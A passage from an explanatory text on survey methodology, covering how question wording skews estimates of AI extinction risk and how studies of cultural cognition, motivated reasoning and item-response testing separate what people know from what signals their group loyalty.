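The AI Impacts survey includes a cleaner experiment on how to ask about timing. It defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the researchers estimated the probability that such machines would be feasible by certain fixed years. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach certain fixed probabilities. Both formats ask for the same forecast, but answers to the first implied a 50 percent chance within 34 years, and answers to the second implied 17. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and they weighted them equally to get their headline date of 2047.

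### Does the question assume its answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argues that many of the questions are written from the point of view of people who already believe in existential risk. Some tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He says almost any answer to such a question could then support an alarming conclusion. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the questions carefully before they write down a number.

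Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and regretted it, complains that its question about extinction does not specify how extinction would happen. His complaint is reasonable, but responses to the version that named loss of control suggest that specifying a mechanism can raise respondents' estimates.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to some of the questions more than others. The general extinction question doesn't require anyone to assume that such machines will exist, and a researcher who thinks them impossible can answer zero. Where a question does include the assumption, the effect can be large. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to substitute fully for human labour had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that, among those who answered, the experts' median for extinction by 2100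 was 6 percent, compared with 2 percent without the assumption. The superforecasters' median was 1 percent, compared with 0.225 percent. The follow-up question did not say that AI had to be the cause, which may account for part of the rise. It is rational to give a higher number under that assumption, but it is an error to quote the 6 percent without mentioning the assumption.

Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, replies that it matters whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this. She is right that a survey can't measure opinion on extinction without raising the subject. But the answers don't show how much researchers think about extinction when nobody brings it up.

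In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London analysed survey answers from 4,260 researchers who had published AI papers, collected in the summer of 2024. One open-ended question did not mention extinction: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

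That figure depends partly on how the team drew its categories. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately. One of the alignment answers was about using AI for increasingly high-stakes decisions without knowing that it is aligned with human interests. The respondent may have meant a catastrophe or a more limited harm, such as poor care in a hospital. Together, the three categories would reach at most 8.4 percent, since one answer could fall into several of them. The great majority of researchers would still have named something else.

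O'Donovan and colleagues present their result as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks, and they criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Their open question provides better evidence than that survey of what researchers worry about most, but very little evidence of how probable they think extinction is. A researcher who puts the chance at 5 percent and sees fake news every day may well write "misinformation", for much the same reason that only 4 percent of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause of extinction. The 3 percent is a share of researchers and the 5 percent is a probability, so they don't contradict each other.

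Neither survey necessarily represents the whole field. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, according to Scientific American, and roughly one in seven took part. The London team reports a response rate of 7.6 percent. People with strong views about AI risk, in either direction, may have been more likely to respond.

### Agreeing, order and "don't know"

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer reads out, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The classic test is to reverse the statement. In the 1970s Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one random group of Americans whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60 percent did. They asked another group whether they agreed that social conditions were more to blame, and about 57 percent did. If the groups were alike, at least 17 percent of people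 would have agreed with both statements.

There seems to be no published experiment of this kind on AI extinction. Elsey and Moss compared "agree" with "support", but both formats presented the same positive statement, so the comparison can't measure acquiescence. A proper test would give half the sample a reversed version, such as "Reducing the risk of extinction from AI should *not* be a global priority". If 59 percent agreed with the original, 26 percent agreement with the reversed version would indicate that acquiescence has little effect, while 45 percent would indicate a substantial one.

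Earlier questions can change how people interpret later ones. The AI Impacts survey contains a possible case, though it is not a clean experiment. One group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and another group estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together.

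Before giving that date, the second group considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the manual skill surgery requires may have made full automation seem further off. But only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so Grace and colleagues can't say how much of the 69-year gap comes from the order of the questions.

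Pollsters have to present questions and answers in some order, but they can vary it and record which order each person saw. Pew Research Center's *AI and its impact questionnaire* (2025) includes instructions to show a pair of questions in random order, reverse the list of answers for some people, and save the order in the data, so that analysts can check whether it affected the responses.

A "don't know" option reduces the number of made-up opinions, as it did with the invented Public Affairs Act, and it can also change how far apart two groups seem to be. O'Donovan and colleagues asked university researchers whether AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before training on their text or images. Forty-seven percent thought so, compared with 37 percent of the British public in an earlier survey. But 25 percent of the public had said "don't know", compared with 5 percent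 of the researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share in favor of requiring permission was just under 50 percent in both groups.

### What a better question would look like

A belief question that took these results seriously would begin by finding out whether the respondent has an opinion at all. It could then read:

"How likely is it that AI will cause the death of every human being by the end of 2100? If you have no view, please say so."

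The question specifies one outcome, one cause and one date. Permanent loss of human control would need a separate question, because the AI Impacts wording combines it with extinction and a respondent may think one is far more likely than the other.

Respondents would choose from a printed scale with as many options below 1 percent as above it, for example "impossible, 1 in 10 million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10, 1 in 2, 9 in 10, certain", with the percentage beside each. Anyone who chose 1 in 2 would get the follow-up about whether they were just unsure. Because people are drawn to the lowest number on offer, a random half of the sample should see a scale whose lowest number is 1 in 1,000. If answers at the bottom of the full scale shift to the bottom of the shorter one, they mean "very unlikely", and the analyst should report them in those words.

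Respondents would use the same scale for nuclear war and for a few events with known frequencies, such as death by lightning. Karger recommends including events with known frequencies because they let researchers test which format produces accurate answers. Someone who puts death by lightning at 1 in 10 is not giving usable probabilities for anything else. An accurate answer about lightning would at least show that a person can tell a small number from a very small one, though she might still be unable to estimate the risk from AI, for which there are no statistics. The published result would give the share of people at each point on the scale, and the share with no view.

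All this would give a fairly trustworthy record of what people believe, but it couldn't show whether someone answered 1 in 100 because they had weighed the argument, trusted a scientist or agreed with friends.

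## Studies of how cultural values shape views of risk

A person may say that AI could end humanity because her friends think so. Psychologists have studied this kind of influence closely for other risks. Cultural cognition is the thesis that people fit their beliefs about risks to the values of the groups they belong to. Researchers have tested it on climate change, nuclear power, guns and nanotechnology, mostly with American respondents. Their best-known result is that Americans who know more science disagree with one another more about climate change. If the same is true of AI, even a well-informed respondent's worry might mainly reflect the views of the people around her.

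### From Douglas and Wildavsky to Kahan

The idea that cultural values shape views of risk comes from *Risk and Culture* (1982), by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. They argued that people single out dangers in ways that support the kind of society they want. Calling an activity dangerous gives a community grounds to restrict it and to blame whoever takes part. People who dislike the activity therefore have something to gain from seeing it as dangerous, while people whose status or income depends on the activity have something to lose.

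Douglas had sorted ways of life along two dimensions, group and grid. Group is strong where people depend on one another for most things, and weak where they compete and fend for themselves. Grid is high where a person's sex, age, family or office determines which roles are open to them, and low where no role is closed to anyone on such grounds.

Environmental danger was the main example. An individualist who values free commerce has a reason to dismiss warnings about pollution, because acting on them would mean restricting business. Someone who respects hierarchy may hear the same warnings as an accusation against the people in charge. An egalitarian who already sees industry as a source of injustice finds it easy to believe that it does other harm too.

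Douglas and Wildavsky's theory describes how a belief serves a way of life, but does not explain how an individual comes to hold it. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his collaborators looked for an explanation in psychology. Kahan admits in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that this approach conflicts with an important part of how Douglas and Wildavsky understood their theory.

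Kahan's main mechanism is motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence to serve a goal other than accuracy. Kahan (2015), in *What is the "science of science communication"?*, gives the example of students from rival colleges who watch a film of a disputed refereeing decision and see different things. When the goal is to stay in good standing with one's group, motivated reasoning is called identity-protective cognition.

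### Measuring a worldview

Testing the theory requires measuring people's worldviews, meaning their preferences about how society should be organised. Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, published the first tests in the early 1990s, using questions from surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents. He built a separate scale for each worldview. Later researchers often found that answers to items on the same scale were only weakly correlated, and that people could score high on scales that were supposed to be opposites. The theory can't predict which risks will worry someone who counts as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

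Kahan's group replaced the separate scales with two, each running between a pair of opposites, so that everyone has exactly one position on each.

| Scale | An item that raises the score | An item that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy against egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
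| Individualism against communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "Sometimes government needs to make laws that keep people from hurting themselves." |

Respondents usually rate their agreement with each item from 1 to 6. Suppose a woman gives the equal-rights item a 5 and the wealth item a 2. The researchers reverse the wealth item by subtracting her answer from 7, which gives 5, so both answers place her towards the hierarchical end. They then combine the items into one score per scale. People who score high on both scales are "hierarchical individualists", and people who score low on both are "egalitarian communitarians".

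The full version has 30 items, and 12 of the 17 on individualism are worded in favour of it. Someone who tends to agree with every statement would therefore look like an individualist. The short version avoids this by using six items per scale, three favouring each end. In an American sample, its reliability (Cronbach's alpha) was 0.84 for hierarchy and 0.76 for individualism, both above the customary minimum of 0.70.

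However, these items are close to ordinary American political opinions. A person who thinks government interferes too much will probably also oppose climate regulation, and it is not obvious that "culture" explains the connection better than "conservatism" does.

How well the scales work also depends on the country. In *Navigating the Cultural Maze*, Borozdina, Tumlison and colleagues (2024) compared answers from 558 people in Arkansas and 1,374 in Seoul. Their questionnaire was derived from Dake's rather than Kahan's, and had three statements for each of four worldviews (hierarchy, individualism, egalitarianism and fatalism). The hierarchy scale's alpha was 0.68 in Arkansas but only 0.36 in Seoul, which implies average correlations between its three items of about 0.42 and 0.16. In Seoul, the hierarchy statement that the best way to get ahead is to do as you are told was associated mainly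 with the individualist items.

The scales also predicted environmental concern differently in the two places. More individualistic people were less concerned about the environment in Arkansas, as the theory predicts, but more concerned in Seoul. Hierarchy had no clear relationship with environmental concern in Arkansas and a strong positive one in Seoul. The two surveys were more than three years apart and had somewhat different subjects, so nationality may not account for every difference. Kahan's own scales might also give more consistent results across countries. Still, a finding about American hierarchical individualists may not apply to people with similar scores elsewhere.

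### The 2012 climate study

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) compare two competing explanations of public disagreement about climate change in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. One, which they call the science comprehension thesis, is that people worry too little because they don't know enough science or can't reason well with numbers. The other is cultural cognition.

In a January 2010 survey, a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults rated how much risk climate change posed to human health, safety or prosperity, from 0 (no risk) to 10 (extreme risk). They also filled in the short worldview scales and answered eight basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses (68 percent knew that they don't). Fourteen questions tested numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Some were very hard. Only 12 percent solved a puzzle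 about the price of a bat and a ball, and 3 percent could work out the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram had a tumour.

People with higher scores were very slightly less worried about climate change, whereas they should have been more worried if ignorance explained low concern. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship. The worldview groups differed far more. Hierarchical individualists rated climate change 3.15 out of 10 on average, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 7.4. Ignorance could not explain this gap, because the hierarchical individualists did slightly better on both tests.

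The average respondent in each group was politically moderate. The typical hierarchical individualist was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the typical egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet Kahan and colleagues report that the gap between the two groups on climate risk was larger than the gap party and ideology would predict even between conservative Republicans and liberal Democrats. This is some evidence that the worldview scales measure more than politics. But twelve detailed questions about government and equality will usually predict opinions better than a couple of political labels, even if both measure much the same thing.

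The gap between egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists was wider among people with higher combined scores for science and numeracy. Egalitarian communitarians with higher scores were a little more worried than those with lower scores (a correlation of 0.08), while hierarchical individualists with higher scores were a little less worried (−0.12).

Their statistical model shows how large the effect was. Let *S* be a person's combined science and numeracy score, *H* her hierarchy score and *I* her individualism score, each measured in standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). Her predicted concern, also in standard deviations, is

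concern = −0.04*S* − 0.46*H* − 0.30*I* − 0.05*HS* − 0.02*IS*.

The last two terms, the interaction, let the effect of knowledge depend on worldview. For a person one standard deviation above average on both worldview scales, each extra standard deviation of knowledge changes concern by −0.04 − 0.05 − 0.02 = −0.11 standard deviations. For a person one standard deviation below average on both, it changes concern by −0.04 + 0.05 + 0.02 = +0.03. Since a standard deviation of concern was 3.4 points, the predicted gap between these two people is about 4.7 points when both score low on knowledge (*S* = −1) and about 5.6 points when both score high (*S* = 1).

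The gap grew by nearly a point, but most of it was already there among people who knew little. Adding the interaction raised the share of variation the model explained from 30 to 31 percent. The two interaction terms were only just statistically significant as a pair, and only one was significant by itself. The researchers point out that effects of this size are common in survey research, but the well-known picture of two lines spreading apart is based on a modest difference.

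For nuclear power the gap also widened as scores rose, but in both groups people with more knowledge were *less* worried than people with less. The difference was larger among hierarchical individualists. The shared decline in worry is easy to miss if one looks only at polarization.

### Why the widening gap matters

The difference between 3.15 and 7.4 is compatible with almost any theory of public opinion. The groups might read different newspapers, trust different experts or have different jobs. People who can't follow the science might also use what people like them believe as a shortcut. Cultural cognition would then be a substitute for understanding, and it should fade as understanding improves, because people who can read the evidence themselves have less need of the shortcut.

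Identity-protective cognition predicts the opposite. If people use their reasoning to stay in line with their group, those who reason better should be better at it, because they are more able to find evidence that suits their side and flaws in evidence that doesn't. This is why Kahan puts so much weight on the interaction between reasoning ability and cultural values.

He and his colleagues also argue that such reasoning can be sensible for the individual, because one person's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate but can have a large effect on her friendships. They imagine an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who could lose friends by telling his colleagues that he is anxious about climate change, and an English professor in Boston who could lose friends by telling hers that the scientific consensus is a hoax. If everyone reasons this way, though, society will be slow to recognise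 a real danger. The researchers called this interpretation provisional and said it needed experimental tests.

Random answers could also make the gap widen with knowledge. Non-attitudes are probably more common among people who know little about a subject, and random answers pull the averages of both groups towards the same middle value. Suppose that the true gap is 5.6 points at every level of knowledge. If 16 percent of the low scorers in each group answered at random and none of the high scorers did, the gap among the low scorers would be 0.84 × 5.6, or 4.7 points. This would be enough to produce the widening in the 2012 study even if nobody was protecting an identity.

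### Three experiments

To find out whether values change how people treat evidence, which a survey can't show, researchers have to give the same evidence to groups with different values, or different evidence to similar groups.

Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman did this in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (2011). They showed a representative sample of Americans fictional authors with excellent credentials, including posts at prestigious universities, and asked whether each was an expert on climate change, nuclear waste or gun control. Half the sample read an excerpt in which the author said the risk was high, and the other half read one in which the same author said it was low.

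Respondents mostly recognised the author as an expert when he agreed with their cultural group. According to the National Science Foundation, which funded the work, individualists were over 70 percentage points less likely than egalitarians to call the climate author an expert when he described the risk as established. When he described the evidence as unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 points less likely than individualists to do so. In a survey from the same project, each group believed that most scientists agreed with it. Kahan writes that, judged against US National Academy of Sciences reports, all the groups were as likely to be wrong as right across the issues.

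Group identity can be hard to separate from trust in a source. A respondent may truthfully say that she relies on experts, yet decide who counts as an expert partly by whether that person agrees with her group.

People had argued about climate change and guns for years, so respondents had had time to learn their side's position. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was new to most people. In polls, the few who said they knew a lot about it viewed it much more favourably than the rest. This suggested the "familiarity hypothesis", that the public would come to like nanotechnology as it learned more about it. Kahan, Braman and three others tested this hypothesis in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), an experiment with about 1,860 Americans. Some read short, balanced information about nanotechnology's possible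 benefits and risks, and the others read no such information.

Reading the same balanced paragraphs moved hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians in opposite directions. Without the paragraphs, about 61 percent of each group were estimated to think that the benefits outweighed the risks. With them, the estimates were about 86 percent for the hierarchical individualists and 23 percent for the egalitarian communitarians.

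Braman, Kahan and colleagues argue in their working paper on the experiment, *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), that the polls had been misleading and that familiarity does not cause approval. People with individualistic values are more likely both to read about new technology and to like it. Values could similarly explain the result of any poll in which people who know more about AI are more, or less, afraid of it.

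The nanotechnology result fits the idea that values affect how people weigh risks better than the idea that people are protecting their standing. People in Oklahoma City or Boston would not have lost friends over their views on nanotechnology, since neither group had a position on it. A general feeling about technology may be enough to explain the result. In a related experiment, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues found that quick emotional reactions explained more of the variation in people's views than any other factor, though values strongly influenced how those views changed with information (*Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*).

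The most famous of the three experiments is about arithmetic. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and two colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream and asked whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
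| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 223 out of 298, or 75 percent, got better. Of those who didn't, 107 out of 128, or 84 percent, got better, so the cream seems to have done harm. Getting the right answer requires comparing these proportions, because the 223 figure stands out and can make the cream look effective. Most respondents got the answer wrong, and the more numerate did better, as one would expect.

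Other respondents saw the same four numbers with different labels. The rows now separated cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns from cities that had not, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. Swapping the column labels changed whether the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime or increased it.

Now the answers depended on politics, which the researchers measured by party and ideology instead of the worldview scales. Among people with low numeracy, those whose side the correct answer favoured were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose side it contradicted. Among people with high numeracy, the gap was 45 points. Numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer favoured their side. The 20-point increase in the gap is the same interaction as before, this time from an experiment.

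### Did motivated numeracy replicate?

The original estimate of that interaction, 20 points, was imprecise. Its margin of error was 16 points, so the true value could have been as low as 4 or as high as 36. The experiment also used only one puzzle, on one political subject.

Later attempts have had mixed results. Nurse and Grant (2020), in *I'll See It When I Believe It*, reported the pattern among Australians interpreting figures about climate change. Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the gun-control experiment with an analysis specified in advance, and did not confirm that numerate people were more biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used a large probability sample of Americans (selected at random instead of volunteering) and reported their result in the title, *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated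 reasoning*.

In a Swedish experiment, people with higher numeracy showed less bias, the reverse of Kahan's pattern. Lind and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated reasoning when assessing the effects of refugee intake*, gave 1,015 adults a similar table about refugees and crime. When the table showed that crime had risen, people who identified mainly with their nation were 18 points more likely to find the correct answer than people who identified mainly with the wider world. When it showed that crime had fallen, the nation-identified group was 20 points less likely to find it.

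Lind and colleagues' result supports the claim that people read figures in ways that suit their side, but it leaves only weak evidence that skill with numbers makes this worse. The result doesn't invalidate the 2012 climate survey, which measured settled beliefs rather than performance on a puzzle, but it removes much of the experimental support for Kahan's explanation of that survey.

### Prior beliefs without loyalty

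Even where the pattern appears, loyalty may not be the cause. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that people who want to be accurate can behave the same way if they start with different beliefs about what is credible.

The experiment on experts shows how this can happen. Suppose Anna and Ben both think that half of well-credentialed authors are reliable, that reliable authors are right 90 percent of the time, and that unreliable ones are right 50 percent of the time. Anna thinks there is a 90 percent chance that humans are warming the planet, and Ben thinks the chance is 10 percent. Both read an author who says that humans are warming the planet.

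For Anna, a reliable author would say so with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and an unreliable one with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, she should now think the author reliable with probability 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.5), or 62 percent. For Ben, a reliable author would say so with probability only 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the same formula gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.5), or 26 percent. They disagree sharply about who is an expert, even though neither has made a mistake or cares what their friends think.

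Much the same could happen with the table of numbers. A physicist who sees data from a perpetual-motion machine will look for an error, and she is more likely to find one than an untrained person. Similarly, a numerate person who believes that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to look again if the table at first seems to show the opposite, and she has the skill to work out what it really shows. She may not check if the table seems to confirm her belief.

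Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021) tried to separate the two explanations in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*. In three studies, they asked people what they already believed about the facts of an issue and adjusted for those beliefs statistically. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but the researchers found no evidence that it did so more among sophisticated thinkers. Sophistication did fairly consistently strengthen the effect of prior beliefs. The interaction between sophistication and political identity that had been taken as evidence of identity protection may therefore show that careful thinkers rely more on what they already believe.

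However, adjusting for prior beliefs can remove part of the effect that Kahan wanted to measure, because those beliefs may themselves come from a person's group. Ben, for example, may think that warming is unlikely because everyone he knows has said so for twenty years. The studies are good evidence about how people respond to new evidence, but much weaker evidence about where their existing beliefs came from.

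One experiment that Kahan describes is harder to explain by prior beliefs. He and his colleagues asked Americans and Britons to judge the same valid evidence of global warming. People who had first read about cutting carbon emissions were more divided over the evidence than a control group. The division dissipated among people who had first read about plans to study geoengineering (large-scale technology to counteract warming). People were randomly assigned to the groups, so prior beliefs should have been about equal across them and can't explain the difference on their own. Kahan thinks geoengineering appeals to people who admire human ingenuity, so reading about it made the evidence less threatening to their identity. Another possible explanation is that people resist evidence of a problem when they dislike the proposed solution, whatever their friends think. That would still be motivated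 reasoning, but the motive would not be to protect their standing in a group.

### Answers that people don't fully believe

All these studies depend on respondents believing the answers they give. But some people give an answer they don't fully believe to show support for a side, which researchers call expressive responding. In 2017 Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's inaugurations and asked which showed more people. Obama's crowd was plainly larger, but 15 percent of Trump voters chose the Trump photograph, compared with 2 percent of Hillary Clinton's voters. It's unlikely that so many Trump voters couldn't see the difference.

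Paying for correct answers is a more general test. If a respondent knows the truth but prefers to give the answer that favors her party, money gives her a reason to answer correctly. Bullock and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions whose answers would embarrass one party or the other, such as whether unemployment had risen under a particular president. In one experiment, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between the parties by about 60 percent. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap fell by about 80 percent.

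The extra reduction suggests that some people were guessing in their party's favour because they didn't know the answer, rather than lying or reporting a belief. They admitted this when they were paid to be honest. They resemble the people who gave opinions on fictitious laws after hearing which party supported them.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) ran similar experiments on perceptions of the economy in *You Cannot Be Serious*, and found that payment removed roughly half of the gap between the parties. The rest could be sincere disagreement, or partisan cheering that a dollar or two was too little to stop. Payment might also hide sincere disagreement, by encouraging people to give the answer they think the researcher wants. For example, a climate change sceptic who knows what scientists say could give their answer for the money without believing it.

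Researchers cannot pay respondents for correct answers about the probability of extinction by AI, because there is no agreed answer. They could pay for accurate descriptions of the arguments, which would at least discourage respondents from caricaturing the other side. Otherwise they have to look for indirect signs that respondents are answering to support their side, for instance by checking whether people who say they expect a catastrophe do anything differently.

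### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that Americans with different values disagree strongly about certain risks, and that those who know more science don't disagree less. Other researchers have found the same on climate change, and Kahan reports it for fracking and private gun ownership in a separate sample of 1,800 people from 2014. Teaching the public more science probably won't end such disputes on its own.

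Researchers disagree about why this happens. People may be protecting their standing in a group, but different prior beliefs, random answers from people without opinions, and answers meant to show support for a party could each produce part of the pattern. The claim that reasoning ability itself makes people more biased is the most doubtful. It is also uncertain how far any of this applies outside the United States.

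Kahan argues that polarization is the exception. Americans with different politics do not divide over artificial sweeteners, medical X-rays or the magnetic fields of power lines, although they understand the science of these no better than climate science. In his view, groups usually steer their members towards what scientists know, and this fails only when a position on a factual question has come to signal which group a person belongs to. A widening gap on climate change is therefore not a reason to assume there is one on AI.

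## Tests of evolution and climate knowledge that separate knowing from belonging

If people answer questions about a disputed risk partly to show whose side they are on, asking what they believe is a poor way to find out what they know. In *Climate Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, Kahan tried to measure the two separately for evolution and climate change, using an online YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from spring 2014.

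### From answers to a score

Kahan first measured how well people understood science in general. His 18-item scale included questions about basic facts, problems with percentages and probabilities, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, such as the bat-and-ball problem. The scale's alpha was 0.83.

Counting correct answers would give every item the same weight, however much or little it revealed. Item-response theory instead uses a statistical model of how the chance of a correct answer rises with the ability being measured. In the version Kahan used, two numbers describe each item:

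*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

*P* is the probability that a person answers the item correctly, and exp means *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in the brackets. Researchers estimate the person's ability, *θ* (theta), from all her answers and measure it in standard deviations from the average, so an average person has a *θ* of 0, and someone with a *θ* of 1 does better than about 84 percent of people. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a person has a 50 percent chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. An item with an *a* of 0 would be useless, because the best and worst informed people would have the same chance of getting it right.

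For the true-or-false statement "Electrons are smaller than atoms", people one standard deviation below average had a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, so *b* = −1. Average people had a 70 percent chance. Rearranging the formula gives *a*(*θ* − *b*) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. For an average person, *θ* − *b* is 1, so *a* = ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

A question about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere (nitrogen) was harder. An average person had a 20 percent chance of answering correctly, and a person one standard deviation above average had a 50 percent chance, so *b* = 1. For an average person, *θ* − *b* is therefore −1, which makes *a* = −ln(0.2 / 0.8), or about 1.39.

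| Chance of a correct answer | Ability 1 below average | Average ability | Ability 1 above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrons are smaller than atoms | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| Nitrogen is the main gas in the atmosphere | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| Humans developed from earlier animals | 50% | 55% | 65% |

Both values of *a* are rough calculations from percentages Kahan reports, not his published estimates. The 84 and 6 percent in the table are calculated from these values.

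### What the evolution question measures

The last item in the table comes from the National Science Foundation, which used it to test Americans' knowledge of science. Respondents were asked whether it was true that "human beings, as we know them today, developed from earlier species of animals". Over the range in the table, the chance of a correct answer rises by 34 points for electrons and 44 for nitrogen, but only 15 for evolution. The same calculation as before gives the evolution item an *a* of only about 0.3, so a "false" answer is very weak evidence about how well someone understands science.

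The item also works differently for different people. Differential item functioning occurs when people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering an item correctly. Suppose a maths test includes a problem about sailing boats. If pupils from inland schools do worse on it than coastal pupils who are equally good at maths, the problem partly measures knowledge of sailing. A gap caused only by differences in maths ability would not be a flaw in the problem.

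Kahan compared more and less religious people, measuring religiosity by churchgoing, prayer and how important people said religion was to them. On the electron and nitrogen items, the two groups did equally well at each level of science comprehension. On the evolution item, among people with average science comprehension, about 80 percent of the less religious answered "true", compared with about 30 percent of the more religious.

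Religious respondents' chance of answering "true" fell slightly as their comprehension rose, and even in the top 1 percent it was only about 23 percent (±13 points). People in that top 1 percent will usually solve the mammogram problem, which only 8 percent of the sample got right. Most of the religious people among them had very likely heard what biologists say about human origins.

Kahan gave this version to only half the sample. The other half saw the same statement preceded by "According to the theory of evolution". This is an attributing clause, which makes the question about what a source holds instead of what the respondent believes. With the clause, correct answers rose from 55 to 81 percent, and more and less religious people of equal ability gave very similar answers. Most religious respondents therefore knew what the theory says about human beings, although many were unwilling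 to call it true.

They may not have known much else about it. The clause makes the item so easy that a person could get it right just by knowing what the word "evolution" means. Kahan cites several studies in which believers in evolution understood natural selection no better than disbelievers. Few in either group could explain it well, even among college biology students. In a classroom study by Anton Lawson and William Worsnop, the students who reasoned best learned the theory best, but those who had started as disbelievers were no more likely to believe it afterwards.

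The General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, also included an experiment with several wordings of the item. The National Science Board's *Testing Alternative Wording of the Big Bang and Evolution Questions* (2018) reports that more people answered correctly when the question asked what scientists believe.

More people also answered correctly when the question was about elephants instead of humans. In one such experiment, about three-quarters of respondents were right about elephants and half about humans, according to Science News Explores' *U.S. grasp of science is improving — but there’s a catch*. The elephant question had no attributing clause, so respondents were giving their own beliefs. If the two groups were alike, roughly half the people who would reject evolution for humans accept it for elephants. This fits the survey results in *Empirical Tests of Knowledge and Belief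 Conflict for the Religious Public* (Evans, 2018), which found that most American Christian groups disagree with scientists about human origins but no religious group is in conflict with science as a whole.

The answer options also affect the results. Pew Research Center (2019) used to ask whether living things had evolved before asking about God's part in it. According to Americans United's *How Many Americans Reject Evolution?*, the share of Americans who rejected evolution fell from 31 to 18 percent when Pew offered "God guided or allowed it" from the start.

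Kahan thinks the original item measures cultural identity. The experiments partly support him, since they show that it measures something other than knowledge. But a woman who thinks God guided the development of humans has a sincere belief that neither "true" nor "false" describes well. Her answer may differ from an atheist's because they disagree about God, whether or not she cares what her church would think of it.

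### Rating the risk of global warming

Kahan next looked at how people rated the risk that global warming poses to "human health, safety, or prosperity", on an 8-point scale from "none at all" to "extremely high risk". The ratings had a correlation of −0.65 with political outlook, meaning that people further to the right tended to rate the risk lower. This correlation was about as strong as the one between party and ideology (0.64), the two answers Kahan had combined to measure political outlook.

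The ratings were also closely tied to beliefs about the facts. In earlier work, Kahan had combined the risk item with questions on whether the planet is warming, whether humans are causing it and whether the consequences will be bad. The combined scale had a very high alpha of 0.95. People apparently tend to accept all of these claims or none of them, rather than assess each one separately.

In the 2014 survey, 75 percent of people to the left of the average political outlook said that human activity was the main cause of warming. Among people to the right of it, 22 percent said so, and 58 percent said there was no solid evidence of any warming.

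When Kahan treated this belief as an item on a science test, it failed in the same way as the evolution item. Among people with average science comprehension, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80 percent chance of giving the scientifically correct answer and a conservative Republican had less than a 20 percent chance. Among people one standard deviation above average, the figures were 90 and 13 percent. The gap widened with comprehension, as in the 2012 climate study, and the same competing explanations apply.

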